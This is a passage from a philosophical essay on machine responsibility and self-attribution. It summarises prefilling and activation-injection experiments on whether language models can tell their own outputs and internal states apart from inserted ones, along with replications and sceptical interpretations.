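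A historicist would therefore do better to ask whether a machine has had a real opportunity to examine and revise the values it started with than whether somebody designed it. A child has years to disagree with her parents and change. But a language model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so a change of mind in one conversation may have no effect on the next unless developers store it or retrain the model.

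If a machine is not accountable, there may be no person who is. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that designers and users may be unable to predict what a learning system will do, and that responsibility traditionally requires both control and knowledge. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. A company that knowingly releases an unpredictable system can still be responsible for taking that risk, much as a drunk driver is responsible for starting to drink.

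### A model that disowns a word

A system can meaningfully endorse its choices only if it can tell them apart from things other people make it do. Researchers have tested this using "prefilling", in which someone else writes part of a model's reply. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. The company first published these experiments in October 2025.

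In one of them, Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He inserted a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's own reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that word or it was an accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that they had not meant to say it.

Lindsey then repeated the test, but changed the model's internal activity before the inserted reply. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded the model's activity when someone asked it about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. He added this pattern while the model was processing the sentence. The model then tended to accept "bread" as intentional, and sometimes invented a reason why the word had come to mind.

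He tried this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, he added the pattern for an unrelated word, to check whether any disturbance would make the model accept the reply. Adding the matching pattern only after the inserted word did not have a similar effect. This suggests that the model used its earlier activity, and not just the text of the conversation, to judge whether the word was its own. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the other models showed a smaller one.

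The available success rate comes from a different experiment, in which Lindsey added a concept and asked whether the model noticed an injected "thought". With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail, that the setting is unnatural, and that the mechanisms could be shallow and narrow. He does not claim that the models have human-like self-awareness or subjective experience.

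Other researchers have repeated this detection test on models with public weights. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts in a Qwen and a Llama model. Both models detected many of the injections but often named the wrong concept. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials, 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also reproduced the effect in a Qwen model, and found that information about the injection appeared in the middle layers and faded before the output, so the model's answers may understate what it can detect.

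The replications support the claim that models can detect changes to their internal activity, but not the claim that they know their own thoughts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether a model that reports an injection is representing its own state or merely responding to something irregular, as a smoke alarm responds to smoke without representing itself as having detected any. Models often name the wrong concept, which fits the simpler explanation that they are responding to an irregularity, although their correct answers show that some information about the injected concept can reach their reports.

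Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models can say when someone else has written part of their reply, which gives the inserted-word test some further support. But the mechanism behind these reports becomes active only just before the model assesses whether this has happened, so it does not seem to continuously monitor the model's output. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may reject an inserted statement because it is harmful or out of character, without detecting that it was inserted. This explanation is less likely when the inserted word is harmless and random, like "bread".

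Keshet says there is no evidence that language models attribute actions to themselves. Lindsey's experiment is at least limited evidence that they do, because a model's answer about whether it meant a word depends on what was happening inside it beforehand. But a model can wrongly accept a word as its own, as it did with "bread", which Lindsey chose and put into the reply. A model might also disown a word it really produced if it judged ownership by how likely it had been to say the word, and sampling happened to select an option with a 9 percent probability.

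People make similar mistakes. Many participants in the choice blindness experiments defended a photograph they had rejected, but that did not make it the one they had chosen. Similarly, someone who forgets posting a letter has still posted it. To find out whether the shop's assistant gives refunds because it weighs customers' losses, we should vary the losses and see whether its offers change. Asking it afterwards whether it meant to give a refund would mainly test how well it keeps track of what it does.
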